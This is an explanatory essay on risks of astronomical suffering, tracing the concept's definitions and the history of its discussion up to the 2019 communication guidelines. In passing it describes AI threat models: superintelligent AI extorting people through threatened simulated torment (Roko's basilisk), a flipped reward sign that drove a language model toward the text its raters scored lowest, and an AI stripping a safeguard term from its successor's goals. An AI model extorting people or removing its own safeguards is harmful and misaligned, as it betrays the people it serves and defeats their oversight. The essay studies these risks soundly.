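# The growing openness about risks of astronomical suffering since the late 2010s

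## What suffering risks are and how they were discussed before 2018

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible future events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The idea is related to, but newer than, existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Writers on s-risks mostly focus on advanced technology, such as space settlement, AI far more capable than people, and computer systems that can themselves suffer. Until about 2018, many of the people who worried about such futures said little about them in public. They have since discussed them more openly, though still not completely.

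### How it could come about

In *A typology of s-risks* (2018), the researcher Tobias Baumann sorted the scenarios by what produces the suffering. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a side effect. Suppose an advanced AI system wants to predict how people will act, and the most efficient method is to simulate huge numbers of minds in enough detail that they feel pain. The system may be indifferent to the pain, or it may prefer a painless method but be unwilling to use the extra resources.

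In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose. For example, one of two warring powers might threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless the other yields, then carry out the threat. Suffering inflicted out of sadism, hatred or a wish for revenge is also agential. A natural s-risk arises without any powerful agent. The hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth, for instance, might also exist on a great many other planets. If humans had put the animals there by terraforming, Baumann would call the result incidental. He finds natural s-risks the least worrying, since there is no sign of alien life and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

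Factory farming is the usual analogy for an incidental s-risk, because its aim is cheap meat and the animals' suffering is a by-product. By 2020 the industry killed about 70 billion land animals a year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. Baumann still doesn't count it as an s-risk, because he reserves the term for suffering several orders of magnitude greater than current levels.

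Max Daniel divided s-risks differently in *S-risks*, the written version of a 2017 talk, naming accident, conflict and evil intent as the routes to them. He illustrated conflict with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man called Matt has to make Greta, a human mind uploaded to a small device, work as a virtual butler. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she experiences months of solitary confinement in what are seconds for him. Daniel noted that one Greta is not an s-risk. Matt wants her obedience and takes no pleasure in her misery. Baumann's scheme would class this case as agential because the harm is deliberate, while Daniel kept it separate from evil intent. The distinction bears on how likely s-risks are. Daniel agreed that nobody is likely to build an AI whose final goal is suffering, so if s-risks depended on that, there would be little reason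 to worry about them.

### Two definitions

The older definition of suffering risks, from *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017), requires suffering that is both intense and astronomical in extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

When the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute devoted to s-risks, began posting its research agenda online in December 2019, one reader asked about a future like that of 1950s science fiction, where people settle planet after planet and make each one roughly a copy of Earth. With enough planets, the total suffering would far exceed all suffering in history so far, so the scenario seems to meet the definition of an s-risk, yet life on each planet would be no worse than life on Earth today. The reader wasn't sure that such a future would be a catastrophe. A staff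 member replied that the definition was already under discussion, and the Center soon changed it.

The 2020 agenda therefore refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that present actions could influence. The same wording now appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay that the Center later revised.

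The newer definition therefore compares an event with the suffering someone expects in the future, not with Earth's past suffering. If someone expects the future to hold a million times as much suffering as Earth's past, an event that adds a thousand times Earth's past suffering would be only 0.1% of the expected total. It easily qualifies as an s-risk under the old definition but may not under the new one. Someone who expects a nearly painless future would apply the term to much smaller events. The new definition is sensible for an organization deciding what to work on, because it picks out whatever makes up a large share of the problem. It is less useful in discussions between people with different forecasts, who may disagree from the start about what an s-risk is. That may be why the older wording has survived. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson 2025) still uses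 it, as does the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place.

### Overlap with existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He also charted risks by scope (how many they affect) and severity (how badly). Sotala and Gloor pointed out that a later version of the chart has a column for "hellish" severity, one step beyond "terminal", but that Bostrom put no concrete outcome in it. They proposed placing s-risks there, since a civilization, like a person, can meet a fate worse than death.

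On this view s-risks are the worst x-risks, which is how Daniel introduced them and how the LessWrong wiki describes them, but the two categories only partly overlap. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay gives the example of an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. With ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, that future has gone very well by most standards, but it contains suffering on a scale beyond anything in history. The event is therefore an s-risk but not an x-risk. An extinction that leaves an empty universe is an x-risk but not an s-risk. An AI that kills everyone and then builds a workforce of suffering machines would be both.

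Whether every s-risk is also an x-risk depends on what "potential" means. In 2019 the Center added a passage to Daniel's text about a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Anyone who thinks this could be humanity's full potential must hold that the happiness outweighs the suffering, but those who reject that view can still count every s-risk as an x-risk.

Sotala and Gloor separated three outcomes that tend to be lumped together as "s-risks". They score a mostly happy life +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and non-existence 0. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, the −1 lives outnumber the +1 lives at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber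 them across all the lives that will ever exist. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept either of the first two outcomes for the sake of a larger good, but the pan-generational one is bad on almost any view.

### The movement and the moral views behind the worry

Most of this discussion took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its members expect to hear why a cause should take priority over others, not only why it is good. In the spoken version of his 2017 talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, Daniel took it for granted that preventing s-risks is good and asked whether it could be the best use of anyone's time or money. The answer depends on how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can do about them, and how many people are already trying.

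Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The case for it relies on how many minds could exist in the future. Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Longtermists have usually taken such figures as a reason to prevent extinction, because so many good lives are at stake. But with a population that large, the number of terrible lives would be enormous even if they were a small proportion of the total.

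Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. People hold these views for different reasons. Some think that helping the worst off matters most, and others that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Some believe that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Others share an old idea, found in Epicurus and in Buddhism, that happiness is only the absence of suffering, which would mean that creating more happy beings adds no value.

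A simple calculation, following the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay, shows how this changes priorities. Let H be the happiness and S the suffering one expects the future to contain, and let k be the amount of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering, in one's own view. The expected value of the future is H − kS. Preventing extinction, considered only as a way to ensure there is a future, does good if H/S is greater than k and harm if it is smaller. Some prominent effective altruists had privately put H/S at a million to one. The essay calls that far too high, but grants that the ratio is probably above one and perhaps well above it. If k is 1,000, preventing extinction does far more good than harm at a ratio of a million, but far more harm than good at a ratio of ten. Two people can therefore disagree about preventing extinction because they weigh suffering differently,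 expect different futures, or both.

The strictest versions of suffering-focused ethics have a well-known implication that few people can believe. If only total suffering counts, and pinpricks add up, then a world of seven billion people under torture is better than one where an unimaginably large population lives in bliss except that each person suffers one pinprick. Many suffering-focused thinkers avoid this conclusion by denying that small pains ever add up to torture, or by giving happiness some weight.

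### Open texts and few readers

Before 2018, anyone with an internet connection could read about s-risks, under that name or another, so "taboo" is too strong a word for the subject. But hardly anyone outside one small group took it up, for reasons that ranged from its unpleasantness to strategic caution.

People discussed very bad futures before the term "suffering risks" existed. A former member of the Extropians mailing list, a meeting place for technological optimists in the 1990s, recalled about twenty years later that they had discussed rogue AI, runaway nanotechnology, hostile aliens and pandemics. They mostly talked about being wiped out. They also talked about futures that nobody would want to live in, but there they worried more often about human values drifting than about anyone suffering. This account rests on one person's memory, which that person described as fuzzy.

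Brian Tomasik, a software engineer who had run a website of essays on reducing suffering since about 2006, wrote the first sustained treatment of these risks. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes how space settlement could multiply suffering through the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulations with sentient inhabitants, and "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a large AI system that resemble a brain's pain mechanisms closely enough to suffer. In the current text, which he revised until 2019, Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents.

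Tomasik also considered the objection that humans may be kinder than the average alien species, so it would be better for us to settle the territory first. He scored settlement by aliens at −1 and settlement under humane human control at −0.5. But he gave even odds that the process would not stay under humane control, which would bring the score back to −1. Expansion from Earth therefore averages −0.75, which is better than staying at home only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the territory is above 75 percent. He thought a probability that high was hard to defend. He admitted that the inputs are guesses, and other guesses reverse the answer.

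Tomasik reasoned that those who want to settle space will probably succeed, so opponents would gain more by accepting settlement in exchange for safeguards against suffering than by trying and failing to stop it. He credited this idea to Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, whose argument for cooperation he had at first resisted.

Tomasik co-founded the Foundational Research Institute in 2013, in July according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. The institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, in March 2020. In *Our Mission*, an early mission statement, Lukas Gloor wrote frankly that the institute studied how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future.

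In September 2016 David Althaus and Gloor published the institute's essay on astronomical suffering, subtitled "A Neglected Priority". They conceded that each scenario was speculative, but argued that only one of many has to happen, so the combined probability may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish how high the probability is, and a long list of sufficiently tiny probabilities still has a tiny sum. They called their organization the only one with s-risks as its main focus. In a footnote they added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had put significant effort into the problem, and they thanked Shulman and Bostrom in particular, so the small group did have outside contacts. Bostrom's well-known 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses "mindcrime", the harm an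 AI might do to conscious minds inside its own simulations.

Sotala and Gloor then published on the subject in an academic journal, *Informatica*, in a 2017 issue on superintelligence. They discussed reasons for optimism, including the argument that people are mostly lazy and seldom cruel, so meat grown from cells could end factory farming once it is cheaper. The counterargument was that efficiency might just as well favour suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters. They suggested, following Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Berkeley institute, that it may be safer never to give an AI a full description of what humans value, because one flipped sign would make it pursue the reverse. They also proposed a modest fallback goal in case an AI's main goal fails, but warned that if the fallback is to reduce suffering, a rival AI can extort concessions by threatening to create some.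 They found little earlier research on the subject.

The same year, Daniel made the case to newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI. A misaligned AI might create suffering minds as workers or test subjects, much as evolution produced animals that are steered by pain. A later critic thought this unlikely by default, because an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to prefer their suffering to their absence. The critic considered conflict and threats the more plausible route. This objection does not address Daniel's point about non-human minds, but nobody knew whether suffering is ever an efficient way to run such a mind, and his point depends on that.

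Daniel said that, as far as he knew, the Foundational Research Institute was the only effective altruist organization that focused explicitly on s-risks. He acknowledged the worry that the topic was "just too weird" to attract support, but replied that people had also laughed at concerns about superintelligent AI ten years earlier. When the talk reached LessWrong, one reader was puzzled by the stir because they had thought s-risks were already conventional wisdom on the site. Another had known of the idea but assumed that s-risks were much less likely than extinction, and had concluded, in their view now wrongly, that there was no need to worry about them.

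## Why people avoided the subject, and what became of each reason

People had five main reasons to keep quiet about risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks). Talking about threats might encourage people to make them. Describing the worst possible outcome might help someone create it deliberately or make it easier to cause by accident. Pessimism about the future might drive someone to violence. The subject also upsets people, and working on it can make someone look strange.

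Much of the vocabulary for such worries comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information and lists some thirty kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, since knowing that a fission bomb can work may be all the guidance a capable team needs. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing out the most effective ways of doing harm saves an adversary from searching through countless others. The paper only catalogues these harms and does not estimate how common they are or whether the benefits of openness outweigh them, so a worry can fit one of its categories and still be negligible.

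The five worries fit his scheme roughly like this:

| Worry | Bostrom's categories | What a cautious writer would withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk of threats invites threats | Commitment hazard, knowing-too-much hazard | Details of which threats would work, and on whom |
| A description of the worst outcome helps to bring it about | Idea hazard, attention hazard | Designs, and perhaps the topic |
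| Pessimism inspires violence | Ideological hazard, role model hazard | Some combinations of claims, and publicity for attackers |
| The subject causes distress | Psychological reaction hazard, evocation hazard | Vivid detail |
| The subject looks strange | Signaling hazard | The topic |

Withholding details does fairly little harm. A researcher can explain why conflict between AI systems might be dangerous without working out which threat would hurt most. Withholding the whole topic does much more, because people can't work on a problem they've never heard of. It may also fail. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, citing *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. LessWrong had the same problem the year before his paper came out.

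### Threats and Roko's basilisk

Bostrom pointed out that blackmail works only on a target who knows about it, so learning of the threat leaves the target worse off. On this reasoning, a writer who explains how an AI might threaten people could be delivering the threat for the AI.

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko made an argument of this kind, which the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* sets out in detail. The argument relies on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player nothing. Under causal decision theory, agents should consider only what their choice causes, so each player should defect, since that earns more whatever the other does. This seems wrong when the other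 player is an exact copy, because the two will choose alike and would both do better by cooperating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed a "timeless" decision theory under which agents who understand each other's reasoning well enough can cooperate, even if they live at different times.

Roko observed that such agents might also be able to blackmail each other. Suppose Alice lives before Bob but knows exactly how he will reason. If Bob will reward her for leaving him money and punish her otherwise, she has a reason to leave it, although he doesn't exist yet. In Roko's version, Bob is a benevolent superintelligent AI that would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore commit itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. It would single out people who had thought about this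 argument, since they would be best placed to simulate its reasoning, so merely reading the post was supposedly dangerous. Roko meant this as an objection to building such an AI, though editors of the website RationalWiki later took it for an argument in favour.

The nickname "Roko's basilisk" comes from a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that erases the mind of anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky replied to Roko, partly in capital letters, that nobody should think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted the post with its comments and banned the topic. Years later he explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. One LessWrong user objected that, without nearly bulletproof reasoning, people could justify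 almost anything by saying that a post might make a dangerous AI more likely.

The ban lasted five years, according to the *Roko's basilisk* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, and it made the argument famous. RationalWiki gave the argument its own article, and in 2014 it appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and in *Slate*, which called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Many outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky had banned the argument because LessWrong users believed it. The essay *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes much of that myth to the ban, which left users little opportunity to correct it on their own site. Roko came to regret the post too, IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* reports.

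LessWrong commenters who criticized the basilisk argument objected that once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would use up resources and change nothing. The AI would therefore have no reason to carry out the threat under causal decision theory, which is the most popular theory among working decision theorists according to the Alignment Forum article. This is the best reason to think most decision theorists would reject the basilisk, though it isn't a poll of them.

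The blackmail doesn't work under the rival decision theories either. Timeless cooperation requires each side to know a great deal about the other, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knows enough to fall victim to such blackmail even on purpose. The AI would also do better to let people believe in the punishment and then not carry it out, and it would gain little by threatening someone who is certain to refuse.

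Yudkowsky has illustrated that last idea with a game in which two people divide $10. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6, and both get nothing if he refuses. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other player slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so committing to an unfair demand in advance is no better than asking for the fair share. This is a sensible policy, but nobody has proved that it generalizes, and there is still no formal account of what a world without successful blackmail would look like.

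A more serious version of the worry is that powerful agents that exist at the same time, and can watch one another, might make ordinary threats, with no messages from the future involved. Sotala and Gloor warned about extortion of this kind. A paper that worked out the most effective threat against a particular system might help an extortionist. But the system's designers also need to understand extortion before they build it, because a policy of refusal deters threats only if it is already in place. So there is a case for being careful with particular details, and researchers have since written openly about the general problem.

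### Describing the worst outcome

Someone who wanted to cause astronomical suffering might also learn how from the literature. The basic idea that computers could hold suffering minds might matter more to them than any technical detail. But they would still need to know how to build such minds, and would need enormous resources to run them. Writing that only raises the possibility of such minds provides neither, though a detailed design could provide the knowledge.

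The argument about errors, which Sotala and Gloor took from Yudkowsky, is more developed. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Yudkowsky last updated in December 2017, gives it in full. Yudkowsky's "hyperexistential risk" is the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Engineers might write a complete description of human values, V, into an AI that tries to maximize V. An AI that maximized −V would have the worst possible aim, yet its design would differ only by a minus sign. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray that flipped a single bit might turn the first AI into the second. An extortionist could also use the description of V to work out which outcome to threaten.

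Engineers could guard against a flipped sign in an AI's goals by adding a decoy, a term W that makes the AI regard a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst thing that could exist. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with such paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. Yudkowsky didn't expect this fix to last, because a capable AI would notice that nobody would ever make the paper if its goals didn't mention it, and so would leave W out of its successor. A decoy event that happens occasionally anyway might be kept, though the AI would waste some effort preventing it.

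Yudkowsky preferred to leave V out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. People labelling outcomes would mark death and everything worse than death as "bad". If the AI's goals were flipped, it might still kill everyone, but it wouldn't have the information needed to find anything worse. Yudkowsky thought that an AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it, whereas fates worse than death are a narrow range of outcomes that designers can stay well away from.

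One reader objected that an AI that doesn't distinguish death from worse fates would have no basis for choosing between them, and wouldn't help a severely ill person who begs to die. Another doubted that a machine could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because finding out whether someone values a cheeseburger requires comparing having one with not having one. The second objection looks stronger now that language models learn from human writing, which describes what people dread as well as what they enjoy.

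In 2019 researchers at OpenAI reported a real case of a flipped sign. They were training a language model to continue passages of text in a positive tone, using a reward r learned from people's ratings. To keep the text fluent, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural language, KL, so the model was supposed to maximize r − βKL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the reward. Normally that would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. As a result, the model maximized −r − βKL, which meant writing fluent text that people would rate as low as possible. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

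The accident supports Yudkowsky's claims that a capable team can reverse a goal without noticing and that the reversed system can optimize for whatever its makers marked as worst. But the damage was some obscene text, and the raters' instructions had nothing to do with published writing on s-risks. Engineers can follow the principle of separation from hyperexistential risk only if someone explains to them what to stay away from.

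### Violence in the name of ending suffering

A reader who believes that preventing suffering matters far more than anything else, and that the future will contain a great deal of it, might conclude that human extinction would be good and try to hasten it. Bostrom used the term "ideological hazard" for cases like this, where an idea does harm by combining with other ideas that are false or incomplete. The harm could occur even if the writer didn't intend that conclusion and only one reader in a million acted on it. For this reason, the 2019 communication guidelines addressed a combination of beliefs.

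On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Baumgartner's *Killing for Nothing* (2025) and other accounts describe his motive as opposition to life itself. Pozzoli's *Murder of the Universe?* (2025) reports that he spoke in a recording of hoping to rid the planet of "the disease of life", and that he chose the clinic as a symbol of reproduction. An FBI spokesperson told The Washington Times (2025) that investigators believed antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong, had motivated him.

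Most antinatalists, including the philosopher David Benatar, reject violence and want people to choose to stop having children. The Palm Springs bomber went further and called himself a promortalist and an efilist, using the two labels interchangeably. Efilists, whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, think it would be best if all sentient life ceased. The Long Beach Post's *Efilism, the ideology behind the Palm Springs bombing, has been spread online* traces efilism to Gary Mosher, a New Jersey man who has promoted it in hundreds of YouTube videos. Analysts define promortalism differently. Pozzoli says promortalists think it desirable to stop existing but oppose harming others, while Baumgartner says they think sentient beings should die sooner rather than later, with or without their consent.

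In their accounts, Baumgartner, Pozzoli and the journalist Max Read mention no link between the bomber and s-risk writing. Read wrote in *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism* that, as far as he could tell, the bomber had no presence on LessWrong and no interest in AI safety or effective altruism. The bomber's website linked to antinatalist forums, YouTube videos and transcripts of recordings attributed to the Sandy Hook school shooter.

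Efilists share a moral premise with some of the people who worry about s-risks. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* traces efilism to negative utilitarianism, the strictest kind of suffering-focused ethics, which recognizes no duty except to minimize suffering. It quotes a leading efilist: "If you could end suffering tomorrow, probably anything is justifiable". It also estimates that there are perhaps a few hundred efilists. Grey Dynamics' *Efilist Bombing* judged the attack an isolated case and efilism a low-risk threat. If that estimate is roughly right, though, even one bomber is a high proportion, so the movement's small size is not very reassuring.

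Ideas were not the only influence on the bomber. According to Read, the FBI also mentioned the recent suicide of a friend. A clinical psychologist who had worked with violent offenders commented under Read's article that people can be severely mentally ill and still express superficially coherent views. Pozzoli showed how closely the bomber imitated earlier killers. The bomber tried to livestream the attack, and his website used a question-and-answer format like that of the 2019 Christchurch shooter. Bostrom had called a similar danger "role model hazard", citing the copycat suicides after Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*.

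It is also unclear whether less discussion would have helped. The bomber said he wanted "to get people's attention", and he spent much of his half-hour recording complaining that social media companies censored efilists. He might have attacked anyway if they hadn't, but his complaint suggests that silencing a bleak philosophy can give its angriest followers a grievance.

The Zizians, a small group whose leader goes by Ziz, were much closer to the people who discussed s-risks. The Nation (2025) reported that Ziz considered the group's members the only true rationalists, intent on solving Roko's basilisk, and believed the greater good can excuse violence. Read traced their militant veganism to negative utilitarianism. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) counted six deaths linked to the group and seven members in jail awaiting trial. Fortune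 (2026) reported in February that the Maryland trial of three of them on drug, gun and other charges would not begin until June.

The dead include a landlord, the parents of one member, and a US border agent. Killing them would do nothing to bring about extinction or prevent astronomical suffering, so the case is poor evidence for the particular path to violence that people feared. It is better evidence that someone who takes extreme moral arguments very seriously can come to excuse violence for other purposes.

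Suffering-focused writers have answered mainly by arguing for cooperation. Tomasik had already argued that opponents of space settlement would gain more by bargaining than by fighting. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes "Why altruists should be cooperative". Vinding adds, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, that people without a commitment to virtue may be more likely to do extreme harm. Others have argued that even someone who cares chiefly about suffering should probably support AI alignment, because a misaligned AI might create suffering on a vast scale. The same writers are generally lukewarm about preventing extinction, however, so their advice gives people who accept the worrying premise strong reasons to work peacefully with everyone else, but does not remove the premise.

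### Distress

People may also avoid the subject because it is horrible. Bostrom's term "psychological reaction hazard" covers information that makes the person who receives it miserable. If that happens to researchers, some may leave a field that needs them.

There is little evidence on how often the subject distresses people. Most of it concerns the basilisk, and none of the accounts here includes a count of those affected. Roko's post mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called, whose worry had caused "terrible nightmares", but this report is secondhand and the person wished to remain anonymous. A reader who had seen the post before its deletion thought it could do an unlikely but extremely bad kind of harm, as well as a milder kind already visible in the post. The Nation wrote in 2025 that the basilisk is still traumatizing for many rationalists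 and can be "emotionally debilitating" for those who believe in it. By contrast, the writer Gwern Branwen observed that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take it very seriously.

The basilisk is also unlike most s-risks. It frightens people because it singles them out for punishment, whereas most s-risk scenarios involve beings who don't exist yet. Dread of those scenarios is probably closer to what people feel about other catastrophes. For example, one scientist who had worked on AI until 2015 later described a personal crisis about whether AI could destroy humanity and whether to continue the work.

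Whether it is right to spare someone bad news depends partly on what they could do about it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a dying woman's only son has been killed in a distant war, and she will die in peace if the letter telling her arrives late. The case for delay is strong because she can do nothing for her son, although on some views of what makes a life go well, not knowing is still worse for her. Readers of work on s-risks, by contrast, may be able to help prevent the outcome. They can weigh their distress against the good they might do, and some will reasonably decide not to read on.

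Bostrom also observed that a vivid description can set off reactions that dry prose would not. This "evocation hazard" is a reason to write soberly and to warn readers before graphic passages. A writer can explain why an AI might run painful simulations without describing what the pain is like.

### Looking strange

The reputational worry is the only one of the five that applies mainly to the topic as a whole. Bostrom wrote that serious academics may shun a subject that attracts crackpots, because working on it suggests that they are flaky too. This harms researchers who take up the subject and don't deserve the reputation, and it harms society if the most capable researchers and their funders avoid an important subject. Leaving out the details doesn't help, since the name of the subject is enough to put people off.

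Peter Hurford, an effective altruist, described the same problem as a budget of "weirdness points". Someone who argues for veganism, anarchism and mind-body dualism at once is less likely to persuade anyone of any of them. Raising s-risks uses up many of these points, because a newcomer has to take seriously both superintelligent AI and computers that can suffer, and then perhaps a moral theory that gives happiness less weight than usual.

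The blogger Ozy Frantz disagreed with Hurford, arguing that a writer who spends years defending popular opinions gathers an audience that likes popular opinions and will be appalled by a sudden essay on insect suffering. Looking strange from the start, Frantz argued, attracts people who are open to strange ideas. That may be good advice for a small research field, which needs a few committed people more than wide approval, but it is less useful to an organization that hopes to influence governments.

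In the second half of the 2010s, it became normal to talk about "AI safety", and people worried about extinction from AI began using the phrase as a euphemism for preventing it, according to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom the blogger jbkjr quotes in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). The same reluctance to speak plainly probably helps explain why few people wanted to bring up outcomes worse than extinction.

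Another option is to discuss odd ideas in private first, and Bostrom cited some evidence in its favour. A study of the committee that sets US interest rates found signs that members voiced less dissent once they knew detailed transcripts would be published. People may also think more freely about s-risks when a half-formed idea can't embarrass them. But if researchers keep everything private, they can't show outsiders that their work is careful.

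Attitudes to extinction have changed a good deal since then. In 2025 Yudkowsky and a co-author published a book with the blunt title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the basilisk still comes up. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of the book called the basilisk a "belief" that is "even more unhinged than it sounds", and cited Yudkowsky's old ban on discussing it.

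## The 2019 communication guidelines and the dispute over them

In 2019 two groups of longtermists agreed on how to write about the far future. Those who worried mainly about suffering would be more careful when expressing pessimism, and those who worried mainly about extinction would acknowledge more often that humanity could survive and the future still go terribly. Each group had its own guidelines, which circulated only in private for months.

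The first group centred on the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent organization of the Foundational Research Institute. In its review of 2019, the foundation wrote that the two camps had hardly collaborated until 2018, although they shared many philosophical views and a concern about AI, and that its work on s-risks had therefore received less attention than it could have. For about four years the foundation had been asking outsiders for feedback, and in response it had moved from public moral advocacy towards research. Its partner in 2019 was Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was then the program officer for effective altruism at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

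### Three beliefs and four rules

The foundation's managers wrote their text in March 2019 and revised it until 10 September. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, aimed to minimize the number of people who hold three beliefs at once:

- Negative future: on its current course, civilization will probably produce more disvalue than value.
- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always do whatever has the best expected results from one's own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and the values of most other people.
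- Taking ideas seriously: one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally, and look for creative and unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone with all three beliefs might still do nothing harmful, but the managers thought the combination greatly increased the risk. As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people read about s-risks and 10% of them come to expect a negative future. If 1% of those are naive unilateralists, and 10% of the unilateralists take ideas seriously, ten people hold all three beliefs. Halving any of the percentages leaves five. The foundation already argued against the second belief, and it didn't want to discourage the third, which it considered a core idea of effective altruism, so the first was left as the one to reduce. But in the example, halving the first percentage means 5,000 fewer people expect a negative future, and they might have been right to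 expect it, while the number who hold all three beliefs falls by only five.

The first belief is also partly a moral one, because it depends on how much happiness one thinks it takes to make up for suffering. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect a very positive long-term future on empirical grounds. They added that the best case for working on reducing suffering rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do it. So the foundation was asking moral philosophers as well as forecasters for restraint, and much of the later dispute was about that.

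The managers gave several reasons for restraint. People with all three beliefs might obstruct the work of others who want a flourishing future. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and might well increase suffering. Even the suspicion of such plans could shut s-risk researchers out of work on AI alignment and drive away donors and recruits. The managers expected careful writing to build trust and lead to joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and better access to large donors. They thought many of the recommendations were worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

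Their four rules covered all public communication, including personal blogs, social media and scholarly publications.

The first rule was to minimize the chance that a reader would contemplate causing extinction. Writers should consider what people might conclude from a text or from a garbled version of it. The managers saw particular danger in presenting efforts to increase extinction risk as praiseworthy, drawing attention to the option of destroying the world, and suggesting methods. If such ideas were central to a text, the writer should reconsider publishing it. Links beside this rule led to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism" and to a paper by Simon Knutsson, who later became the guidelines' main critic. In general, the managers recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad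 overall". They thought there were already plenty of theoretical articles. Writers could share riskier material with other researchers in private documents, as the foundation had already done successfully to raise awareness of s-risks.

The second rule was balance. Anyone who still wanted to discuss fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept them. The managers suggested citing works such as Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future and Carl Shulman's essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. For near-term suffering, they suggested speaking of quality of life, or of suffering as something everyone agrees is bad, instead of naming a suffering-focused view. They did not ask anyone to lie, and honesty took priority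 over cooperation if the two conflicted.

The third rule was to promote cooperation and compromise. The unilateralist's curse, an idea on the reading list, explains why the managers worried about even a few readers. When many people can each take a drastic step alone, the decision falls to whoever overestimates its benefits most. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly thinking the step worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

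Under the last rule, writers should use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are integral to the main point, and should add context. Such descriptions might provoke rash decisions and make particular outcomes seem more likely than they are.

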